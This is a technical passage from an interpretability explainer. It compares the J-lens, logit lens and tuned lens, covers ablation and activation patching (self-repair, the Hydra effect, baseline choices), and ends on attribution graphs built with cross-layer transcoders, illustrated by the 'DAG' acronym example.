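The swap is a more specific test, since it has to produce a particular new answer. The researchers measure how much of the state lies along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 then answers 6 instead of 8. On 50 prompts of this kind, J-lens swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider"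 before it has computed "8". This is evidence against the objection that the swap works because the "spider" vector already contains some of "8".

Gurnee and colleagues accept that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly because they did not build it for that purpose. In their experiments, the directions that best predicted the output were not the ones that best revealed or drove the computation behind it. The argument is reasonable, but it rules out the easiest way to check a lens, which is to compare its readings with the model's output. A J-lens reading therefore needs an intervention to support it.

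It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from correcting the coordinates. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, discusses versions of the J-lens that count only the effect on the current position. These scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from including later positions. This makes sense for a fact such as Michael Jordan's sport, because a model may recall "basketball" when it reads "Jordan", but the word is more likely to appear later in the sentence than immediately after the name. The reviewer adds that Gurnee and colleagues still found the restricted version better than the logit lens in earlier layers, which a score based on the best layer would barely reflect.

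Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless call the plain logit lens "a very useful tool" in practice. In the layers where it works, it shows much of what the J-lens shows, and the two agree closely near the output. Gurnee and colleagues also found the logit lens more useful than the tuned lens for inspecting intermediate steps.

### The first third of the network

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens all fail to give meaningful readings. Their top tokens almost never agree, and their predicted distributions are far apart. Yet the logit-lens and tuned-lens vectors for the same token have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while the J-lens vectors are nearly orthogonal to both.

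The agreement between the logit lens and the tuned lens is weak evidence that either is right. The cosine compares only their matrices, and in these layers the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity. Nearly all the difference between their predictions comes from the constant $b_\ell$, since the two lenses gave almost the same distribution when Gurnee and colleagues removed it. The tuned lens therefore predicts better here by adding the same vector for every input. If Gurnee and colleagues also started training from the identity, as in the original method, the matrix would match the logit lens simply because training barely changed it.

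For reading early directions, it matters more that the J-lens vectors are nearly orthogonal to the unembedding rows. The averaged derivative includes the residual connection, so a token's J-lens vector is a multiple of its unembedding row plus the contribution of the indirect paths. In the two-token model, B has the unembedding row $(0, 1)$ and the J-lens vector $(2, 1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.45. A value near zero means that the indirect part outweighs the direct part or cancels it. Across randomly chosen directions, a token's direct score would then be almost uncorrelated with its J-lens score. Part of the difference between the two vectors may come from averaging over later positions, which the residual connection cannot reach.

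This is good reason not to treat an early direct projection as an estimate of a direction's average total effect, but it does not show that the J-lens is right instead. In early layers, the J-lens vectors of all tokens lie mostly within a small subspace, so the lens distinguishes tokens poorly and its lists are mostly noise. Early directions may still have large effects. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that the derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B are largest in early layers, so small changes there tend to affect the output more than later changes do, even though no lens translates them into sensible words.

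Gurnee and colleagues leave two explanations open. The early layers may contain nothing that the model could readily put into words, or they may contain such concepts in a form that the J-lens can't read. One experiment suggests that the model's processing itself changes with depth. The researchers replaced a country name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the residual state moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, it switched sharply. This measurement did not use the J-lens, yet the change came at the same depth where J-lens readings start to make sense. When the input was a single country, its name began to appear in the J-lens before that depth, so the early readings are not entirely empty, but like many early direct projections, they showed the current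 input.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that a modified J-lens, the R-lens, gives far fewer incoherent tokens in early layers. Removing the R-lens's directions for intermediate concepts also affects the model more than removing the J-lens's. The R-lens sometimes finds concepts that the J-lens never shows, especially ones that occur only in early layers. The J-lens's failure to show concepts in early layers is therefore at least partly a limitation of the method.

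### The cost of averaging and linearization

The J-lens treats the later layers as linear and uses one matrix for all contexts. Yan and colleagues analyze both approximations by comparing the average derivative with the best linear prediction of the later final states. The two would have the same slope if residual states followed a normal distribution. Residual states do not, so the slopes differ, and even the best linear prediction misses whatever is nonlinear. On Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger in layers further from the output. Yan and colleagues offer this as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers.

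Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, consider the comparison with a normal distribution a poor basis for the method because residual states contain a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. They also object to the averaging, since an average matrix need not behave like any of the matrices being averaged. For example, 90-degree rotations to the left and right both preserve a vector's length, but their average turns every vector into zero. In four open models, they found that the average derivative stretches its main directions quite differently from the derivatives on individual prompts. In their account, the J-lens favors directions whose effects are consistent across contexts.

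Better averaging helps somewhat. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of position pairs with the largest derivatives, the number of places where an expected concept appeared among the lens's top ten tokens rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt, averaged over six tasks. Multi-step facts showed no gain, and keeping only 1% of the pairs reduced the average to 16.5. Another variant, the J++-lens, sorts residual states into eight clusters and averages the derivatives within each. It then combines the eight matrices using weights chosen for how well they reveal known intermediate concepts, so it is partly a trained method.

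### Replications and models where the J-lens adds little

The invited review included an independent replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a J-lens computed from 25 texts. The replication reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and typos, and the reviewer also counted associations as a success despite low scores. The poetry and arithmetic replications failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because the model is weaker. On multi-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better in every case. Pairs such as France and Paris may be so closely related in this model that changing one partly changes the other. The reviewer accepts the paper's main claims and recommends the J-lens for suggesting hypotheses, but expects it to miss some concepts and falsely indicate others. Errors in a J-lens vector should matter more in an intervention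 than in a reading, because an intervention adds the error to the model's state.

The J-lens's least favorable results come from GPT-2, where an independent replication found it worse than the logit lens at ranking the model's next token in all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 Small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens worst at this task. But in the replication it was also worse at ranking tokens up to five positions further ahead, which is harder to explain because the J-lens is built from effects on later positions. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text when computing its matrix improved its average rank about twentyfold in GPT-2 Small, but the logit lens still did better. The replication did not test whether the J-lens finds unstated concepts, and the logit lens already works fairly well on GPT-2. The results give reason not to assume that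 the J-lens improves every model's readings, but they do not contradict the findings on Claude.

Small model size alone does not explain the failure. *The Jacobian lens*, a chapter of an online guide, describes a model with 0.8 billion parameters completing a French sentence about the season after summer. In the middle layers, the J-lens ranked "season" and "summer" first or second, while the logit lens placed them at rank 999 or lower. *J-Space* (2026) tried the spider question on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4b. "Spiders" appeared in the J-lens at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, whereas "spider" became visible in the logit lens only after layer 26. These are single examples, and the J-lens's advantage in Gemma appears well after the first third of the network.

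*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tests the lenses more broadly on fixed directions, which are closer to SAE decoder vectors than whole residual states are. The researchers trained hidden behaviors into Qwen3.5-4B, extracted the main directions in which the weights had changed, and checked how high a word describing the behavior ranked when they projected those directions. Within individual layers, the J-lens gave a better typical rank than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings. It seldom helped when they combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. The J++-lens improved on the logit lens in all 12 settings. For directions taken from differences in activations, the J-lens and J++-lens both gave mixed results, and the J-lens did not always help where the logit lens already ranked the word first.

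### Concepts without a token of their own

All three lenses describe a vector using single tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this among the J-lens's main limitations, along with the restricted range of layers where it works well. If a word consists of several tokens, the J-lens may show only a fragment of it, such as "black" for "blackmail" or "phot" for "photosynthesis".

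To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens. They averaged the model's residual states just before each of about 12,700 common words, then calculated the direction that best separates those states from the ones before other words. Unlike the J-lens, the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens. But because it is fitted to the states that precede a word, it sometimes shows the model's eventual answer too early, as the tuned lens does.

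Even a longer vocabulary would not cover everything an early direction can do. In the sentences about Mary and John, the early heads mainly pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred. Whether that position favors "Mary" or "John" depends on the order of the names, so its effects on particular names should largely cancel when averaged over contexts. The J-lens could therefore miss the role of these heads, even though its derivatives include the path through attention.

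### Concepts that appear without being used

A token in a J-lens reading may also have no effect on what the model does on that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four. They then swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

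When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping the vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

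## Ablation and patching, and how they can mislead too

Gurnee and colleagues found where Sonnet 4.5 uses the concept "Spanish" by changing the model's activations and comparing its answers. The two most common experiments of this kind are ablation, which overwrites a component's output, and activation patching, which replaces it with the component's output on another prompt. In both, the later layers respond to the change, so the result includes the paths that a direct projection leaves out. However, the later layers' response can make an important component look unimportant, and the result also depends on the choice of replacement output.

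### What the experimenter replaces and what responds

To ablate a component, an experimenter runs the model on a prompt, overwrites the component's output with another vector, and lets every later layer compute from the altered residual stream. The change in the model's output is the total effect of exchanging the original vector for the replacement. Three replacements are common:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
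- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on another prompt, and researchers average the resulting effects over several such prompts.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, chosen for comparison. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The model first runs on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", while the experimenter saves its activations. It then runs on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one component's output copied from the clean run. If "Paris" becomes more likely in the third run, that output carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

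In path patching, the experimenter replaces a component's output for only one chosen reader, such as a later head or the unembedding. All other components still receive the original output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe two circuits that ordinary patching cannot tell apart. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A's output and boosts or cancels its signal. Path patching distinguishes them because only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

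| Experiment | What changes | What may respond | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, mean or resample ablation | The component's output, for every reader | All later components | Total |
| Activation patching | The component's output, for every reader | All later components | Total, for the difference between two prompts |
| Path patching to the unembedding | The component's output, for the unembedding only | Nothing | Direct |
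| Path patching to one later component | The component's output, for that reader only | That reader and, in some versions, the layers after it | Part of the indirect effect |
| Keeping the component but giving later ones their ablated values | The later components' outputs | Nothing | Indirect |

An experimenter can also replace one component while holding a single later component at its original output. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, call the result a controlled direct effect. It excludes the route through the held component but includes every other route, so it generally differs from a direct projection.

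### What each baseline assumes

Zero ablation relies on zeros representing the absence of a signal, which is doubtful for a component like L0H2 in GELU-4L. That head writes nearly the same vector on every text, so zero ablation removes a vector that the later layers have always received. Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant and removes only what varies, but the average may be a vector the component never writes. If a component writes 1 on half of all texts and −1 on the other half, its mean output is 0. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output from another prompt, which is a naturally occurring output but one seldom found in combination with the rest of the original prompt. It also inserts information about the other prompt, so McGrath and colleagues, who consider it the most principled choice, recommend averaging over many replacements.

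Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these baselines on one scale. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true and a false version of a statement. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on the original prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner. A replacement value $v$ then has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

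The original activation has a dose of +1, the partner's has −1, and the neutral midpoint has 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation of the true statement then has a dose of −3, so it pushes the neuron three times as far toward "false" as the false statement does, instead of just removing the signal for "true". The dose also changes from pair to pair, so an average over many zero ablations mixes interventions of very different strengths.

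The choice of corrupted prompt in a patching experiment matters as much. One method, used to locate factual knowledge in GPT-2 XL, adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words. Zhang and Nanda compared it with replacing those words with similar ones. With noise, the effect of restoring groups of neighboring MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16, at two to five times the height seen with replacement words. They also found signs that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. In the sentences about Mary and John, the name-mover heads normally gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", the weights were 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacement words where possible.

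The replacement words determine which components the experiment can find. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" locates components that handle the landmark, while comparing it with the same phrase in Italian locates those that handle the language. Neither comparison can detect a component that only registers that the answer should be a place, because the answer should be a place in both prompts.

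Finally, the experimenter has to choose how to measure the output. Probability can hide components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the corrupted prompt left the correct name with a probability of only 0.03, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The logit of the correct token alone also reflects shifts common to all logits, so Zhang and Nanda, like Heimersheim and Nanda, prefer the difference between two logits. Across twelve models, *Through the Looking Glass* found that the drop in that single logit and the margin over other tokens indicated opposite directions of effect in up to 45% of cases, with the highest rate in GPT-2.

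### Breaking an answer and restoring it

Patching can run in either direction. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary for the model's answer. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can identify different components.

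They illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the answer. When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, denoising the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron fully restores the answer, because its saved activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. A search that relies on denoising would therefore find the late neuron but miss the early head.

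If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, denoising finds both, but noising one at a time finds neither, because the other still works. Large models often behave somewhat like this when researchers ablate parts of them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues compared projection with ablation for every attention and MLP layer of their 32-layer Chinchilla model. They used factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset. A typical one, about a baseball player, is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they measured the logit of the model's top-ranked token relative to the average logit over the vocabulary.

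They measured a layer's importance in two ways. The unembedding-based measure was the layer's direct effect, calculated by projection. The ablation-based measure was the total effect of replacing the layer's output at the last token with its output on 15 other prompts.

McGrath and colleagues expected ablation to give a larger number than the vocabulary projection, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the projection gave the larger number. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers.

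To find out why, they ablated one layer and then projected the output of every later layer again. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 promoted the answer more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Later MLPs also changed. Many had been lowering the answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The total compensation for ablating layer $m$ is the sum of these changes:

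$$\mathrm{CE}_m = \sum_{k \text{ after } m} \left(\mathrm{DE}_k^{\text{ablated}} - \mathrm{DE}_k^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{DE}_k$ is the direct effect of a later attention or MLP layer. Compensation followed the lost direct effect most closely at attention layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that contributed 1 logit would lower the answer's logit by only about 0.3. Later attention layers provided more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early. At layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs that had been suppressing the answer.

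Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This can't be the general explanation, since the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout.

In early layers, direct effect and compensation were not well correlated. These layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect for later layers to restore. Ablation and projection therefore disagree in the middle of the network because ablation can understate what a layer contributes to the answer, and in early layers because projection misses nearly everything the layer does.

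### Self-repair of single heads

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary training text, using 1 million tokens for most models. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and resample ablation lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

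Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was rarely complete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. For some heads with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect on a token barely predicted what ablating the head would do on that token.

Some of this repair needs no response from any head or MLP. If removing a head changes the final normalization scale from $S$ to $S'$, the logit changes by

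$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

If the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because the smaller scale amplifies every other component's contribution. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, $S/S'$ was above 1 for 91% of tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, but they treat the figure as a rough guide.

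More recent studies found smaller contributions from normalization. Ahmad and colleagues put it at no more than 4.5% of the response they examined. One reason may be that they measured a difference between logits, which rescaling often affects less.

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair only for direct effects, and most early components have almost none. They also observe informally that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. Both kinds of head act early in the circuit that chooses between "Mary" and "John".

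### A second worked example

A toy model shows how the two measures can disagree without any error in either. An early component writes $x_1 = 1$ toward token A. A later layer then adds $\max(0,\ 0.9 - x_1)$ toward A, so the final logit is

$$y = x_1 + \max(0,\ 0.9 - x_1)$$

On this prompt the later layer adds nothing, and the logit is 1. The early component's direct effect is 1. The local derivative is also 1, because the later layer still adds nothing after a small change to $x_1$. But when we ablate the component by setting $x_1$ to 0, the later layer adds 0.9, so the logit falls by only 0.1.

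There is a good case for saying that the component's role is 1, because it contributed the entire logit on this prompt and the later layer contributed nothing. An explanation that attributed most of the logit to the later layer would describe a computation that didn't take place. The value of 1 also predicts the effect of steering, since adding another 1 along the same direction raises the logit by exactly 1.

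The argument for using 0.1 is that people often want to know what would happen without the component. An engineer who removes it to stop the model from writing A will not get that result, and someone who calls it necessary for A is nearly wrong. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a perfectly repaired component is irrelevant, or important and compensated for, but leave the question open. McGrath and colleagues suggest looking to theories of actual causation, which deal with cases where one cause produces an outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced.

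The two numbers support different claims about the direction. The direction does promote A here, and the ablation result doesn't contradict that. But the claim that the model depends on this direction for A is mostly false, and the projection provides no evidence for it.

The derivative is useful because it separates this network from one that erases. In the earlier worked example, the later block subtracted 0.9 of whatever the early component wrote toward A:

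| | Later layer fills in | Later layer erases |
|---|---|---|
| Final logit of A | 1 | 0.1 |
| Direct effect | 1 | 1 |
| Local derivative | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fall in the logit after ablation | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Projection and ablation give the same pair of numbers in both networks, but adding more of the direction has its full effect in one and almost none in the other.

A derivative measured on one text may not hold on others. Suppose the early component writes 1 on half of all texts and 0 on the rest. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, where the later layer cancels any small increase, so the average that a J-lens uses is 0.5. The ablation result also depends on the baseline. On a prompt where the component writes 1, zero and mean ablation both lower the logit by 0.1. Resample ablation lowers it by 0.05 on average, because half of the replacements equal the original.

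### Backups and existing opposition

The two toy networks also behave differently when we remove the early component gradually. The logit drops from 1 to 0.9 and then stays there if the later layer fills in, but falls in a straight line if the later layer erases. Ahmad and colleagues tested which pattern real models follow, using true and false statements in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

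In each model, Ahmad and colleagues identified one or two neurons that accounted for just over half of the margin between "true" and "false". They varied the signal in these neurons step by step and measured the total effect of other directions at each step. Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to its strength. As the signal weakened, 52 of these 68 opposed the correct verdict less or supported it more. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65% to 91% of the variance at intermediate ones. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair occurs mostly because directions that already opposed the correct verdict oppose it less.

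In the same experiment, the researchers had chosen all these directions because words for truth or falsity appeared at the top or bottom of their vocabulary projections. Only one or two directions per model carried the verdict. Others with equally readable token lists had no effect on it or worked against it, so the lists alone were not enough to tell what the directions did.

The conclusion about self-repair is based on one task and on directions with readable lists. The straight lines are also averages over prompts, and they could look much the same if backups switched on at a different strength on each prompt.

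The "Mary" and "John" circuit provides better evidence for dormant backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three name-mover heads from GPT-2 Small changes the correct name's margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing the eight known backup heads as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. The pattern is more extreme in the toy model, where the damage is 0.1 from removing the early component, zero from removing the idle later layer, and 1 from removing both.

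Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, derivative and individual ablation effect in the intact model. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank candidates by how much larger the effect is in the second case. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than chance.

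Both kinds of compensation can occur together. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten GPT-2 XL heads that retrieve the correct name. The rest of the network compensated for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32 of this, other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed the rest.

They then compared Pythia models of different sizes after similar damage. In a further run, they held the copy-suppression heads and selected backup heads at their original outputs, so that these heads could not respond:

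| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall with those heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the margin rises slightly after ordinary ablation, so the damaged heads would appear to do nothing useful. In the largest, about two-thirds of the loss reaches the output. The last column can exceed the first because the other components still respond, and some of them add to the loss. The models date from 2023 and were tested on one sentence pattern, so the trend may not extend to current ones. But the results do show that a rate of self-repair measured in a small model can't be used as a correction for a larger one.

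Compensation also makes it risky to add up results from separate experiments. Kadu and colleagues ask whether a head that contributes 0.5 would still do so after an earlier head had changed. Patching one head at a time generally can't answer this, so they recommend measuring the output $Y$ in four combinations:

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are replacement outputs for the earlier and later head, and 0 means a head keeps its original output. If $T$ is zero, the later head's effect is the same in both cases. For S-inhibition and name-mover heads in GPT-2 Small, $T$ was typically 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, but the largest value in a typical run was 17%.

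This is encouraging but narrow. The experiment sets the name mover's output directly, so it excludes the main effect of S-inhibition heads, which is to change where the name movers attend. The toy model also passes this test perfectly, with $T = 0$, because its two outputs add. Its ablation effects still don't add, because in an ordinary ablation the later layer recomputes its output.

### When the code ablates the wrong thing

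All of this assumes that the experiment removes the intended component. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that removed the wrong thing. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads, and each head produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by an output matrix, which mixes the heads. To ablate one head, the program should have set that head's 64 numbers to zero before this multiplication, but it set 64 numbers to zero afterward, which removed a slice of the mixture.

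Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads, using a task in which the model repeats a four-word sequence. The heads' effects in the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top five again had no heads in common. The faulty version also produced a ranked list of heads, so nothing in its results would have alerted a reader to the problem.

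Accuracy was also a poor measure of the ablations' effects. GPT-2 Small answered none of 200 arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% of the copying examples right, but an ablation could make it much less confident in those answers without changing any of them. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which still varied in both tasks.

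With the correct ablation, Huang chose the top five heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for sets of five random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets matched the chosen five.

The evidence that these heads are specific to copying was much weaker. Their average effect on copying was only 0.139 larger than their effect on arithmetic, which implies that removing them hurt arithmetic about two-thirds as much as it hurt copying. Random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference about 8% of the time, and 27% of the time when Huang repeated the experiment with more examples. In DistilGPT2, the chosen heads passed this test. All the ablations replaced activations with zeros, so part of the damage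 may come from activations that never occurred in training.

### Why early components are hard to read

Four of Huang's top five heads were in the first two layers. This result is common and is weak evidence about copying, because ablating an early component gives every later layer an unfamiliar input, even layers that never used the component's information. Zhang and Nanda similarly disregard the large effects they found in the first three layers of GPT-2 XL, because the first MLP strongly affects the output whatever the task.

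A large effect shows that later computation depends on a component, but not what the component represents. Removing the first MLP in GPT-2 Small would lower the probability of "church" after "On Sunday the family walked to the". It would also lower the probability of the correct answer in most other sentences, because later heads use this MLP's output in place of the embedding. It would be a mistake to conclude from the "church" example that the MLP represents churches. This mistake is harder to notice with an SAE feature whose token list begins with "church", because the ablation seems to confirm the label.

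Disrupting early layers can reverse the sign of a patching result. A duplicate-token head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small normally helps the model choose "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the embedding of the second "John", patching made this head look harmful. They suspect the noise disrupted the head itself, because the head reads the embeddings directly.

To find out what an early component contributes, an experimenter has to change one property at a time and measure how much each answer changes. Wang and colleagues altered either the names or their positions and found that the early heads mainly passed on positions. Path patching can then show which later components use the information. A useful test of the layer-3 "church feature" would replace its activation with the value from a matching sentence about a school. If "church" then lost probability to "school" while unrelated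 predictions stayed the same, the model's behavior would support the label. If predictions of every kind became worse, the experiment would show only that later layers depend on something the feature provides.

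## Attribution graphs and the paths from early features

Path patching can test whether a later component uses what the layer-3 "church feature" writes, but the experimenter has to know which component to test. An attribution graph covers many candidates at once by estimating, for a single prompt, how much each active feature contributed to every later feature and to the predicted token. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

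### How to build a graph

MLPs are hard to trace through because they are nonlinear and their individual neurons are hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to imitate them. Like an SAE, a CLT has many features, of which only a few are active on any input. But an SAE rebuilds the vector it reads, whereas a CLT feature reads the residual stream in one layer and helps rebuild the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. It has a separate decoder vector for each of these layers:

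$$m_k \approx \sum_{s:\ \ell_s \le k} a_s\, d_{s,k}$$

Here $m_k$ is the output of the MLP in layer $k$, $\ell_s$ is the layer that feature $s$ reads from, $a_s$ is the feature's activation, and $d_{s,k}$ is its decoder vector for layer $k$. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and an average of 88 were active per token.

To study a prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the CLT features. They hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run, and add a constant error term at each layer and token position to correct the CLT's errors. On that prompt, this local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold above which each feature becomes active.

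The nodes of the graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a linear weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le k < \ell_t} r_t \cdot P_k\, d_{s,k}$$

The target's input direction $r_t$ is the encoder vector for a feature and the unembedding row for an output token. The matrix $P_k$ carries a vector from the source's token position in layer $k$ to the target's position and layer, adding up every route along the residual connection and through the frozen attention heads. If a source has an activation of 3 and the weight is 0.5, the edge is 1.5. The edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold.

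*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) describes these edges as direct effects, but they include paths through later attention heads, which the definition of direct effect given earlier excludes. Suppose a feature adds 1 to a token's logit along the residual connection, and later heads subtract 0.9 by copying the feature's output with the sign reversed, much as the erasing heads in GELU-4L do. The feature's direct effect on the logit is then 1, and its edge to the logit is 0.1.

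### Direct edges and total influence

Early features often reach the output through other features. To include these paths, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all edges and divide those entering each node by their sum. This gives a matrix of shares, $\tilde A$, and the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = \tilde A + \tilde A^2 + \tilde A^3 + \cdots = (I - \tilde A)^{-1} - I$$

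The first term covers paths with one edge, the second covers paths with two, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.

Suppose a "say DA_" feature supplies 60% of the input to the logit of "DAG", and an "Analytics" feature supplies 10% directly. If "Analytics" also supplies half of the input to "say DA_", its total influence on the logit is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Three-quarters of this influence passes through "say DA_".

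The interface for exploring the graphs also lists the tokens that each feature most promotes and suppresses through the unembedding. Ameisen and colleagues note that these lists are typically more meaningful in later layers. In their graphs, features that respond to particular tokens are common in early layers and features that promote particular tokens are common in late ones, which fits the input and output scores of Arad and colleagues. For an early feature, the list and the total influence can differ widely because they include different paths:

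| | Token list | Edge to an output token | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paths included | Residual connection | Residual connection and frozen heads | The same, plus paths through other active features |
| Result | A score for every token | A signed contribution to one logit | A share from 0 to 1, without a sign |

Influence has no sign, so it can't reveal erasure. In the two-token example with one later block, every path to A's logit starts at the early component, so that component's influence on A is 1, although its total effect is only 0.1. The graph does contain the negative edge from the later block, but a reader has to look for it.

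### How "Analytics" leads to "DAG"

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the made-up acronym with "DAG". In the graph, the features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" promote features for writing each word's first letter in the right place, such as "say D_" and "say _A". These promote "say DAG" features, which raise the logit for "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers group them because only the word's first letter matters here.

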